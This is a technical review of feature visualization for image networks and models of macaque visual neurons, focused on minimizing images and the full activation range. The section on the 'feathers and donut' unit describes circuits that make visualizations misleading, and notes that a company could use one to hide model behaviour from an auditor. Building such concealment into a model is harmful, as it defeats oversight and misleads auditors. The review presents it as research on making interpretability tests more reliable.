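Setting a unit to zero can't measure suppression either, because the unit's output on a tense image may already be zero. The effect shares for ResNet-50 therefore measure how much a unit's positive output matters across the range, but not what its negative weights prevent.

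### Sparse autoencoder features

Much recent work on vision models explains the features of sparse autoencoders instead of single units. These features usually have no negative range to sample. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) describes the common designs. The basic version applies a ReLU to each feature, and the JumpReLU version gives each feature a learned threshold that its value must exceed for the feature to be active.

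Images within the positive range can also be unexpected, and researchers differ in how much of that range they examine. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Liv Gorton warns that looking only at top examples can create an illusion of interpretability. She divides the range from zero to a feature's maximum into ten equal intervals and samples images from each. The five features she displays, one per layer, look consistent across the range, but she chose them as examples and doesn't claim to have tested the pattern systematically.

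Later studies often return to images from the top of the activation range. *Beyond Interpretability* (2025) judges features by the images that activate them most, and finds, for example, one that responds to several species of gull. *NeuronEye* (2026) illustrates each feature with its top patches and masks the parts of each image that don't activate the feature. These images can show that a feature has a clear subject at its peak activation, but not whether it keeps that subject at a tenth of that level.

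*Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) uses more of the range in one experiment. A language model has to explain a feature from written descriptions of image patches and the feature's activation on each patch, scaled from 0 to 10. For one feature from a dataset of bird photographs, patches of sky and leaves score 6, grass 5, and feathers 3. The top patches alone suggest that the feature represents the background behind a bird, but an explanation of the full list also has to account for the feathers.

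This method has two weaknesses. The language model receives only the captions, so it can't identify a property that they leave out, such as the direction a curve bends. The same model also predicts the activations that test the explanation. Oikarinen and Weng advise against this because a model that gets a concept wrong when explaining a feature may make the same mistake when predicting its activations, which would give a wrong explanation a good score.

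The instructions also tell the language model that an activation near zero means the feature "did not care" about the patch. This is not always true for a feature that ends in a ReLU, because something in the patch may have suppressed it. *Letting the neural code speak* (2026), which describes neurons in the visual system of monkeys, avoids this assumption. It gives a language model descriptions of the images that produced a neuron's highest and lowest responses, and asks separately which image features excite the neuron and which go with its lowest responses. However, it leaves out images from the middle of the range.

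The two approaches would be easy to combine for vision units. A language model could explain a unit from captions of images in equal-width bands of its pre-activation, both below and above zero, and a different model could test the explanation on new images from every band. For sparse autoencoder features, researchers would have to record each feature's value before its ReLU or threshold. Those values might be harder to interpret, because the autoencoder learns to reconstruct a layer's activity from only the positive outputs.

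## Whether an optimized extreme predicts ordinary behaviour

A good explanation of a unit lets a person predict its activation on images they haven't seen. Images that produce mid-range activations often differ in content from those that produce the highest ones, so a maximizing image is unlikely to be enough to predict the unit's behaviour across its full range. It can mislead by leaving out content the unit responds to, by exaggerating what it does show, or by producing its activation in a way that photographs don't. Minimizing images can mislead in the same ways.

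### Missing facets, exaggeration and different routes

A single optimized image may show only one of the things a unit responds to. *Feature Visualization* shows, by optimizing a varied set of images, that unit 9 in mixed5a responds to several kinds of ball, which one image doesn't reveal. This problem is probably worse for minimizing images, since a single one tends to show only the strongest suppressor.

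An image can also show the right content in an unnatural amount, such as snouts repeated across the whole picture. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) compared the pre-activations that synthetic images and extreme photographs cause in InceptionV1, at both the maximum and minimum ends. The values for synthetic images were almost always about ten times as large.

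Borowski and colleagues tried stopping the optimizer once it reached a natural activation, but the images had low contrast and hardly any recognizable features. Running too many steps therefore can't be the whole problem, since an unfinished synthetic image can match a photograph's activation without looking like the photograph.

This is possible because different inputs can produce the same value. Suppose a snout detector has a weight of 1 on both a fur unit and a nose unit, and a weight of 0.2 on each of fifty texture units. A photograph of a snout that sets fur and nose to 4 gives a value of 8. A fine pattern that sets all fifty texture units to 4 gives 40, with no fur or nose in it. If the weights were negative instead, a minimizing image could reach −40 through the fifty weak connections, while photographs would suppress the unit through the two strong ones. Regularization makes such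 patterns harder to build but doesn't rule them out.

### A unit that prefers feathers and shows a donut

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, built networks in which the two routes differ by design. In their main example, F is an InceptionV1 output that responds to feathers and D is one that responds to donuts. They added a small classifier, E, that outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for a synthetic image. A new unit then computes

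A = ReLU(D − kE) + ReLU(F + kE − k)

where k is a large constant. Let k = 100, D = 3 and F = 8. On a photograph, the first term is ReLU(−97) = 0 and the second is 8, so the unit copies the feather detector. On a synthetic image, the first term is 3 and the second is ReLU(−92) = 0, so it copies the donut detector. Its maximizing image therefore shows a donut, although donuts in photographs have no effect on it.

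The classifier was right 99.5 per cent of the time, including on images from the middle of an optimization run. Changing the visualizations of the whole last layer in this way reduced ImageNet accuracy only from 69.1 to 68.7 per cent.

Their other method needs no classifier. It relies on synthetic images producing much stronger activations than photographs do. They added units to ResNet-50 with biases so low that no photograph activates them, but a synthetic image does. All 512 units in one layer then had nearly identical maximizing images, and the network's accuracy didn't change.

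The circuit with the classifier passes on only positive values, so it doesn't disguise a negative end by itself. Subtracting a second copy that receives −D and −F would disguise it. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a circuit, but a company could add one to hide a model's behaviour from an auditor who relies on optimized images.

### How ordinary networks process synthetic images

Geirhos and colleagues also looked for a difference in an unmodified InceptionV1. They made ten maximizing images for the output unit of each of ten randomly chosen classes. They then used a rank correlation to compare every layer's activations for these images with its activations for photographs of the same class. They rescaled the results so that 1 is the typical similarity between two photographs from the same class and 0 is the typical similarity between two from different classes.

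Through roughly the first two thirds of the layers, the synthetic images scored near 0, meaning that a synthetic cat was about as similar to a photograph of a cat as a photograph of an aeroplane was. The similarity rose only in the last third.

Unfamiliar content alone doesn't explain the low similarity between synthetic images and photographs. The researchers repeated the baseline with NINCO, a set of photographs of things outside ImageNet's 1,000 classes. In all but the last few layers, two NINCO photographs of the same class were still more alike than a synthetic image and an ImageNet photograph of its class.

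The result shows that synthetic images cause unusual activity, but it is weaker evidence that they affect the unit through a different path. The correlation includes every value in a layer, and many of those values barely affect the chosen unit. Comparing attributions instead of activations would limit the test to the values that raised or lowered the unit's activation. The scale is also sensitive to noise in early layers because it divides by the difference between two baselines, and activations for two cat images may be only slightly more similar than those for a cat and an aeroplane. Geirhos and colleagues dropped the few layers where the baselines were less than 0.01 apart.

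They tested only maximizing images of output units, where the class label identifies what the image should show. Minimizing images have no such label, but they could be compared with the unit's bottom exemplars instead of class photographs, using random photographs as the baseline. If minimizing images were no closer to the bottom exemplars than to random photographs, they would be a poor guide to what suppresses the unit in practice.

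### Why two extremes guarantee so little

Even if the network processes an optimized image along the same path as ordinary images, that image shows the unit's behaviour at only one point in its range. Geirhos and colleagues proved that we can infer little about the unit's response to other images from the minimizing image, the maximizing image and the unit's value on each.

Their argument uses an "image" that is a single number, x, between 0 and 1. Suppose a unit has its lowest value, 0, at x = 0 and its highest, 1, at x = 1. Both units in the table fit this description.

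| x | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late-rising unit | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Early-rising unit | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

At x = 0.5 one unit is at its minimum and the other at its maximum, so we can't tell from the two extremes whether the value there is closer to the top or the bottom. Any single prediction is wrong by at least half the range for one of the units, and always guessing the midpoint, without seeing either image, would do no worse.

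The proof covers neural networks in general. For any method of predicting a unit's behaviour from the two images, and any unit that isn't constant, some other possible unit has the same extremes and makes the prediction fail. Adding a minimizing image to a maximizing one therefore can't guarantee a correct prediction. Knowing that the unit's value only ever rises with its inputs doesn't help, but knowing a strict enough limit on how fast the value can change does.

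These worst-case results don't show that training often produces misleading units, and Geirhos and colleagues leave that question open. They found preliminary evidence that simpler units are easier to understand, using 84 InceptionV1 units for which an earlier study had measured how well people could predict activations. People did better on units for which the gradient kept a steadier direction in the first steps of optimization (the rank correlation between the change of angle and people's scores was −0.36). They found no relation between these scores and how far the whole optimization path strayed from a straight line.

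### What optimization does better than a dataset

Optimization was meant to resolve the ambiguity of photographs. If a unit responds to grass and the dataset shows grass mostly under cows, its top exemplars will contain cows, but an optimized image need not. *Feature Visualization* argues for optimization mainly because it separates what causes an activation from what merely occurs alongside the cause. The argument applies at least as well to the negative end, where a bottom exemplar is also a full scene and any part of it might be what suppresses the unit.

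Optimization can also recover several facets of a unit if the researcher penalizes similarity between the images. For unit 97 in mixed4a, this produced four distinct curvy patterns. The variety isn't always natural, however. For the ball detector, the penalty doesn't cleanly separate footballs and golf balls into different images. Earlier methods grouped the dataset images that activate a unit and optimized towards the centre of each group, or started the optimizer from a different photograph each time.

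Regularization trades some of these strengths for realism. A weakly regularized image is free of the dataset's accidental pairings but may look like nothing in the world. Stronger regularization makes the image look natural, but it may bring back pairings such as cows with grass.

### Asking people to predict activations

If optimized images isolate causes, people who see them should predict a unit's behaviour better than people who see photographs. Borowski and colleagues tested this on InceptionV1. In each trial, a participant saw nine images from a channel's low end and nine from its high end, either all synthetic or all photographs, and had to pick which of two new photographs strongly activated the channel.

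Ten people who knew about convolutional networks did this for 45 channels. They were right 82 per cent of the time with synthetic images and 92 per cent with photographs, and on correct trials they answered about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs. Without any reference images, they were close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Channels hand-picked for clear visualizations were only slightly easier than randomly chosen ones.

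A second experiment, with 23 people and 80 channels, varied how many reference images participants saw and whether these included the low end.

| Reference images | Correct with photographs | Correct with synthetic images |
|---|---|---|
| one from the high end | 73% | 64% |
| nine from each end | 91% | 72% |

The two rows differ in both respects, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the low-end images. Borowski and colleagues report that adding these images tended to raise accuracy, as did showing nine images instead of one. They also report that photographs gained more from these additions than synthetic images did. Under the same conditions, accuracy with photographs was almost identical in the two experiments, but accuracy with synthetic images fell from 82 to 72 per cent. The usefulness of synthetic images seems to depend more on the channels and people tested than the usefulness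 of photographs does.

Several participants said the low-end images let them answer by elimination, the shortcut Colin and colleagues later tested. The gain therefore doesn't show that these images improve anyone's understanding of what excites the unit.

The new photographs were also far from typical. Out of 50,000 validation images, the correct answer was always among the 110 with the highest activations and the wrong one among the 20 with the lowest. The researchers chose these extremes to find out how well people could do at best. We learn very little about the images in between from whether people can tell the top 0.2 per cent from the bottom 0.04 per cent.

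Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues later tested the causal claim more directly in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021). They took a photograph that strongly activates an InceptionV1 channel and made two copies, each with a 90 × 90 pixel square covered. They placed one square where it lowered the activation most and the other where it left the activation highest. Participants had to choose the copy with the higher activation. For example, if the channel responds to the grass in a photograph and not to the cow, someone who knows this should choose the copy in which the grass is still visible.

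The researchers recruited 323 people online and gave each of them one kind of reference image.

| Reference images | Correct |
|---|---|
| synthetic | about 67% |
| photographs, alone or mixed with synthetic images | 66–67% |
| none | 60% |

Synthetic images helped, but no more than photographs did. Even without reference images, people did better than chance, probably because they assumed that the main object mattered. Always choosing the copy with the main object uncovered is correct 63 per cent of the time, as is always choosing the copy whose square hides the plainer area. The two lead researchers took the test and scored only 1 to 6 percentage points higher than the online participants, so carelessness doesn't explain the low scores. A large square is imprecise, though, because it may cover both the cause and its surroundings.

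This experiment only used references from the high end, so it doesn't test minimizing images. Reversing it would be simple. Participants would see a unit's minimizing images and decide which of two covered squares raises the activation more. Covering a suppressor should raise the activation, but covering an irrelevant part of the photograph should not.

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* extended the two-ended task to more networks and found that greater scale alone didn't make units easier for people to understand. Its test images also came from the two extremes, so it too leaves the middle of the range untested.

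### Matching real activations

Newer methods are designed to make optimized images more natural without a separate image generator. One of them, MACO (*Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with MAgnitude Constrained Optimization*, 2023), treats the image as a sum of waves. It fixes the strength of each wave at its typical level in photographs, so the optimizer can change only how the waves line up. This limits unnatural contrast, but patterns can still repeat.

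In *VITAL*, Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) match the activations of real images instead of maximizing a unit's activation. They start with photographs of a class for an output unit, or the top-activating patches for a unit inside the network. They record how strongly each channel in a few layers responds to these reference images, then optimize a new image until its channels have a similar distribution of values.

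VITAL compares two distributions by sorting the values of each and pairing them in order, from lowest to highest. Suppose a channel has four positions, with values of 0, 0, 1 and 6 on a real image that contains one snout. An image full of snouts might give 5, 5, 6 and 6. The differences are 5, 5, 5 and 0, so the average squared difference is 18.75, and the optimizer has to remove most of the snouts to reduce it. A method that maximizes the channel's average would give the crowded image a higher score, 5.5 instead of 1.75.

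This is meant to reduce exaggeration, but matching every channel would also copy irrelevant content. If birds in the dataset often stand on grass, channels that respond to grass will be active in a beak detector's reference patches. VITAL therefore multiplies each activation by a relevance score, a form of attribution that estimates how much the activation contributed to the chosen unit. If the scores are accurate, this should keep grass out of the optimized image.

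VITAL's images are much easier to recognize. For ResNet-50's output units, the network assigned 99.9 per cent of them to the intended class, compared with 29.4 per cent for MACO and 21.3 per cent for the standard method of *Feature Visualization*. A separate CLIP model correctly classified 66.6 per cent of VITAL's images, 12.9 per cent of MACO's and 6.7 per cent of the standard method's, compared with 69.1 per cent of real photographs. The standard method often fails to produce an image of the intended class, which is further evidence that one unit can have a high value without natural activity elsewhere in the network.

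In a study with 58 people, participants also rated VITAL's images higher for how well they matched a word or a set of real patches, and their descriptions of the images were closer to the correct class. None of these tasks required participants to predict a unit's activation. In MACO's study, 191 people chose which of two partly covered photographs activates a unit more. Görgün and colleagues ran an additional study modelled on it and report that VITAL did best.

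VITAL relies on its reference images for this realism, so if a unit responds to something that the top patches don't show, VITAL has no target for it. An unrestricted optimizer might find it. The method also averages the sorted values over the references, so for a unit that responds to cats and cars, the target may be a blend that matches neither. Sorting discards the positions of the values, and Görgün and colleagues acknowledge that complex spatial arrangements remain difficult. Natural activity also doesn't prove that an image shows what causes the unit to respond. Geirhos and colleagues point out that a realistic picture of cows on grass would pass their own similarity test even if the unit responded only to grass.

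To visualize the negative end, VITAL would need the lowest-activating patches as references and relevance scores that keep negative contributions. It would then summarize more cleanly what the lowest-activating photographs have in common. It would no longer show how low the unit's activation can go, but that number is not a good measure of suppression.

### A test across the whole range

A person can judge extreme images accurately while knowing almost nothing about ordinary ones. Someone who recognizes a unit's top and bottom 5 per cent of images perfectly, and guesses about the rest, is always right when comparing one image from each end. When the two images are drawn at random, the same person is right only about 59 per cent of the time, because in about four pairs out of five both images come from the middle.

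A decisive test would therefore draw images at random from every percentile of a unit's pre-activation and ask people which of two images produces the higher pre-activation. Separate groups would each see a different explanation made of eighteen images: nine maximizing and nine minimizing images, nine top and nine bottom exemplars, or eighteen exemplars spread over the whole range. Another group would see eighteen maximizing images, to measure what the minimizing ones add. A last group would see no explanation, because people already beat chance by guessing from the main object.

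Accuracy would need to be reported separately for each part of the range. Pairs from the middle will be harder for everyone because their values differ so little, and there the comparison between groups matters more than the scores themselves. Near-perfect scores are unlikely, since even Oikarinen and Weng's weighted lists of concepts left most of the variation in activations unexplained.

If people who saw only the extremes did as well on photographs from the middle of the range as those who saw exemplars from the whole range, an optimized pair would be a fair summary of the unit. If minimizing images helped only when one photograph in a pair came from the lowest few per cent, they would describe a rare extreme. Some photograph pairs should also show the same content that excites the unit, once with the suspected suppressor and once without it. Those pairs would test whether a minimizing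 image helps people predict suppression when that suppression changes the unit's output.

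## Minimizing images for models of neurons in the visual cortex

Neuroscientists also want to know which images drive a neuron to its highest and lowest responses. They can't compute gradients through a brain, and they can show an animal only several thousand images in a session, so they fit a network to a neuron's recorded responses and optimize images on the network. In *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons*, Karantzas, Franke and colleagues (2026) used this method to find images that maximize and minimize the responses of neurons in macaque V1, where visual signals first reach the cortex, and V4, a later area whose neurons respond to textures, shapes and colours. They also measured how well the two extremes predict the responses in between.

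### A network fitted to recorded neurons

The researchers recorded 453 neurons in V1 and 394 in V4, using two monkeys for each area. In each session, a monkey saw between 7,500 and 15,000 different images for 120 milliseconds each. Each image in a small test set appeared 20 to 50 times, so that averaging could remove most of the random variation in a neuron's responses.

The model of a neuron starts with part of a network pretrained to classify photographs. For V1 this is an early layer of ConvNeXt, and for V4 it is roughly the first half of a ResNet-50. A readout then learns where the neuron's receptive field lies and computes a weighted sum of the network's features there. In the terms used for artificial units, each modelled neuron is a direction in one of the network's layers, followed by an activation function. For V4, this function returns z + 1 when z is positive and eᶻ otherwise.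 Its output approaches zero but never reaches it, so an optimizer that lowers the output always has a gradient to follow.

Karantzas and colleagues kept only neurons whose average responses to the test images correlated above 0.4 with the model's predictions. This left 443 neurons in V1 (98 per cent) and 205 in V4 (52 per cent).

### Baseline and skewness

A neuron signals by firing spikes, and its firing rate can't go below zero, so an image can lower the rate by at most the neuron's baseline rate. The researchers measured this baseline as the average firing rate while the monkey looked at a plain grey screen. The table shows two made-up neurons whose firing rate is their baseline plus the image's effect, or zero if that sum is negative.

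| Effect of the image (spikes per second) | Response with a baseline of 1 | Response with a baseline of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| +40 | 41 | 60 |
| 0 | 1 | 20 |
| −5 | 0 | 15 |
| −18 | 0 | 2 |

The neuron with the low baseline behaves much like a unit followed by a ReLU, because its output is the same for −5 and −18. The other neuron's output differs between these two values, so the rest of the brain receives the difference.

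To describe how rarely a neuron responds strongly, the researchers used skewness, which measures how lopsided a set of values is:

skewness = average of (r − mean)³ / (standard deviation)³

Here r is the response to one image. If nine images give a response of 0 and a tenth gives 10, the mean is 1, the standard deviation is 3, and the skewness is 72/27, or about 2.7. If half the images give 4 and half give 6, the skewness is 0. Karantzas and colleagues chose 2, the skewness of an exponential distribution, as the dividing line between non-sparse neurons, which fall below it, and sparse neurons, which fall above it. But the neurons' skewness values form a continuum, with no gap at 2.

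They calculated each neuron's skewness from the model's predictions for 1.2 million photographs. Neurons with higher baselines tended to have lower skewness, as one would expect if their responses move both up and down. But skewness doesn't measure suppression directly, because a neuron with a low baseline can also have low skewness if the feature that excites it is common.

### Finding images for both ends

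The optimizer started from random noise and ran for 256 steps to raise or lower the predicted response. It changed the pixels directly for V1, but for V4 it changed only the phases of the image's Fourier components, as MACO does. The researchers also searched the 1.2 million photographs for those with the highest and lowest predicted responses.

Without a control for contrast, the bottom exemplars might just have been faint images. The researchers therefore masked every image, synthesized or photographed, to the receptive field and scaled it to a fixed norm (vector length), so that all the images had the same overall contrast.

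The bottom images still had clear content. In V1, the top images showed edges and stripes, and the bottom images showed patterns with a different orientation, fineness, stripe position or texture. In V4, the top images showed curved outlines, textures and eye-like shapes, and the bottom images showed other outlines, textures and colour combinations.

Karantzas and colleagues simulated two textbook types of V1 neuron, and neither matched the recorded neurons' minimizing images. A simple cell, which applies one linear filter, had its lowest output for the stripes that excite it most, shifted so that dark and light swapped places. A complex cell, which squares the outputs of several filters and adds them up, had no consistent minimizing images, because any image without the right stripes gives a value near zero.

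To check the impression that each end has consistent content, the researchers used DreamSim, a network trained to rate the similarity of images as people do. For each non-sparse neuron, they tested whether the ten top exemplars were more similar to one another than to random images, and did the same for the ten bottom exemplars. Bottom exemplars resembled one another about as much as top exemplars did. In V4, the difference from random images was significant at both ends for all 168 non-sparse neurons. In V1, it was significant for the top exemplars of 293 of the 315 non-sparse neurons and for the bottom exemplars of 281.

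This shows that the lowest-activating images are not a random assortment. It is weaker evidence that their shared content has a purpose, because the lowest-activating images for a random readout from the same network might also resemble one another.

### Checking the predicted low responses

An optimizer may find images for which a fitted model's predictions are especially wrong, so Karantzas and colleagues tested their images on evaluator models trained separately on the same recordings. For V1, they retrained the same design from a different random start. The original V4 model uses a fixed pretrained network, which a retrained copy would share, so for V4 they trained a different design from scratch. The evaluators also ranked the minimizing images and bottom exemplars among the lowest of 200,000 contrast-matched images by predicted response. The low predictions are therefore unlikely to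 be specific to one network, but a misleading pattern in the recordings could affect both the original models and the evaluators.

The recordings provide a more direct check. For each neuron, the researchers took the test image with the lowest predicted response and looked up how the recorded response to it ranked among the neuron's other responses. For non-sparse neurons, that response ranked low and was below baseline. For sparse neurons, its rank was close to random, although the models did identify the images that excited these neurons most. Sparse neurons respond near their baseline to most images, so they have hardly any low responses to predict.

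This check covered only 75 test images for V1 and 150 for V4, and the monkeys never saw the minimizing images or the bottom exemplars from the large search. Gondur and colleagues did show such images to monkeys in a separate study of V4. They used their models to rank 500,000 photographs, and a typical neuron's response to the lowest-ranked ones was at about the 5th percentile of its responses to random photographs. The neurons also responded less to these photographs than to the blank screen that followed, so the photographs suppressed the neurons rather than merely failing to excite them.

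### How well the two ends predict the middle

If a neuron's response reflects both ends, an image should produce a higher response the more it resembles the top image and the less it resembles the bottom one. Karantzas and colleagues tested this in V4 with about 200,000 computer-rendered scenes of textured objects. They used DreamSim to measure each scene's similarity to the neuron's top and bottom images, then fitted a linear formula to predict the response from the two similarities.

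| Images used for comparison | Variance explained, non-sparse neurons | Variance explained, sparse neurons |
|---|---|---|
| the neuron's top and bottom images | 23% | 13% |
| random images | 4% | 2% |

For non-sparse neurons, replacing either the top or the bottom image with a random one made the predictions significantly worse. For sparse neurons, replacing the bottom image made almost no difference. This is good evidence that the low end of a neuron's response range matters for ordinary images, mainly in neurons that can respond below their baseline.

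The formula leaves 77 per cent of the variation unexplained in the average non-sparse neuron and 87 per cent in the average sparse one. Noise in the brain can't account for this, because the formula was predicting the model's output, which is always the same for a given image. Karantzas and colleagues write that the two similarities approximate V4 responses well, but the 23 per cent they explain in the average non-sparse neuron corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.48. Their maps of the result look smoother than that correlation would suggest because each point is an average over many images.

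Part of the shortfall may come from DreamSim, which compares whole images and can give weight to features that don't affect a neuron's response. The formula did worse in V1 even though the models fit V1 neurons better, and the researchers suspect that DreamSim is poorly suited to the simple features that matter there. The rest may come from features that neither extreme contains.

Larger sets of extreme images are more informative. Gondur and colleagues trained new networks to imitate their V4 models from a limited number of photographs and tested them on random ones. With fewer than about 5,000 training photographs, a set drawn half from the top and half from the bottom gave better predictions than a random set. Photographs from only one end gave worse predictions than random photographs, and so did images synthesized for both ends. Each set of extremes also included 10 per cent random photographs,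 which helps a network learn about the middle.

They also ran an experiment close to the whole-range test that still needs to be done on artificial units. People chose which of two photographs produced the larger response, and the difference between the two responses ranged from very small to very large. Before starting, each person saw 36 photographs from the top of the response range, 36 from the bottom, 18 from each, or none. Everyone learned after each choice whether it was right. People did best after seeing both ends for ten modelled V4 neurons, but for ten ResNet-50 units, seeing both was no better than seeing only the top. Ten of each is a small sample, but the result suggests that the low end is harder for people to use in an ordinary ReLU network.

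### Testing a verbal description of what suppresses a neuron

It can be hard to tell what a set of bottom exemplars has in common. *Letting the neural code speak*, published in May 2026, tests whether words can capture it, using the V1 and V4 models of Karantzas and colleagues. The language model Gemini 3.0 Pro described each end of a neuron's response range from captions of 15 photographs, then turned each description into 15 prompts for an image generator. The fitted model predicted the neuron's response to the new images. Because generators are bad at placing things exactly, the researchers tried many small shifts and changes of size, as well as every rotation, and kept the version with the most extreme response. They gave random photographs the same treatment as a control.

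| Area and end | Target | Neurons that reached it with generated images | With random photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| V4, top | above the 95th percentile | 96.1% | 8.8% |
| V4, bottom | below the 5th percentile | 97.6% | 13.3% |
| V1, top | above the 95th percentile | 96.1% | 8.1% |
| V1, bottom | below the 5th percentile | 56.6% | 23.5% |

The bottom rows include only non-sparse neurons. In V4, the description was nearly always enough to produce a new image with a very low predicted response. This is stronger evidence than the bottom exemplars resembling each other, because the new images were not used to write the description.

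The paper suggests that the result for V1 may be weaker because many different patterns suppress a V1 neuron, so one description can't cover them. It also suggests that language may lack words for an exact orientation or stripe width, but descriptions of the images that activate a neuron most need the same words, and they succeeded for 96 per cent of V1 neurons.

A neuron counted as a success if its single best image reached the target response, which is easier than reaching it reliably. No animal saw the generated images. The photographs came from ImageNet, and the captioning model, the generator and the V4 model were probably all trained on similar pictures, so their agreement may not extend to other kinds of image.

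### The reviewers' objections

The journal eLife published the reviews of *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* with the researchers' replies. The reviewers were largely positive, and the revision changed the wording without adding analyses.

One objection was that equal norms equalize contrast only for a neuron that responds linearly. For example, two patches of four pixels with values of 2, 0, 0, 0 and 1, 1, 1, 1 both have a norm of 2, but a neuron that doesn't respond to values below 1.5 responds only to the first. Karantzas and colleagues accepted the point and now say they can't exclude some effect of contrast, particularly on suppression. An image with low effective contrast for a neuron should only return it to its baseline, so low contrast doesn't explain responses below that. But the visual cortex also has broad suppression that grows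 with contrast, and some bottom images may trigger more of it than expected from their norm.

The same reviewer asked whether the V4 results can be trusted when nearly half the neurons failed the selection. The researchers replied that V4 neurons are harder to model and that the selection protects the findings. The selection makes the results for the remaining neurons more credible but leaves open how common the pattern is in V4. The 168 non-sparse neurons are 82 per cent of those selected and 43 per cent of those recorded.

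A second reviewer questioned the skewness threshold of 2 because the paper illustrated only clear cases on either side. Karantzas and colleagues answered that they chose it for convenience and that the main findings don't depend on it. Reporting the results for several thresholds would have shown whether that was true.

The first reviewer also pointed out that neuroscientists already knew that particular features suppress neurons, and asked what new kinds of suppression the paper had found. In reply, the researchers cited more of the earlier work and argued that their contribution is the broader principle that the features that excite neurons in an area and the features that suppress them come from a shared set. Images that strongly excited one neuron often had strong effects on others, even in another monkey. They also found related patterns in 999 mouse neurons. They have not yet measured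 how the exciting and suppressing features of a single neuron are related, but they saw no consistent opposition between them.

### What applies to artificial units

The difference between neurons and artificial units is largely in their baselines. Gondur and colleagues found a median skewness of 0.87 for V4 neurons. The median for ResNet-50 units after the ReLU rose from 0.99 in an early layer to 4.43 in a late one. But units in NASNetMobile, another image classifier with ReLUs, had a median of only 0.44. That network repeatedly adds the outputs of earlier layers, which probably keeps its units well above zero on most images. Such a unit can signal in both directions despite its ReLU, so its bottom exemplars show differences that reach the next layer. In a late ResNet-50 unit that is usually at zero, the ReLU removes most of those differences.

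A raised baseline may not be enough to make the low end equally informative. Gondur and colleagues trained a classifier to recognize objects from the responses of their V4 models. When they kept only the upper part of each response, the classifier needed 2.5 times as many neurons to reach the same accuracy. For ResNet-50 units, measured before the ReLU, the factor was 1.6. The low values of the artificial units therefore added less information about objects than those of the V4 models, even when they were available to the classifier.

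Other results don't depend on the baseline. Gondur and colleagues found that what excites a V4 neuron barely predicts what suppresses it. The pairs of top and bottom images in late InceptionV1 layers look similarly arbitrary. Bottom exemplars can also help predict a unit whose output never falls below zero. Networks trained to imitate ResNet-50 units after the ReLU did better when they learned from both top and bottom photographs than from top ones alone, probably because a dog detector is easier to learn from images of dogs and other things than from images of dogs alone.

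Researchers can use most of the controls on artificial units too, including matching contrast and generating new images from a description of the low end of the unit's activations. They don't need an evaluator model, because they can run the network itself on any image. For example, they can add the suspected suppressor to a photograph that excites the unit and run the network on the result.
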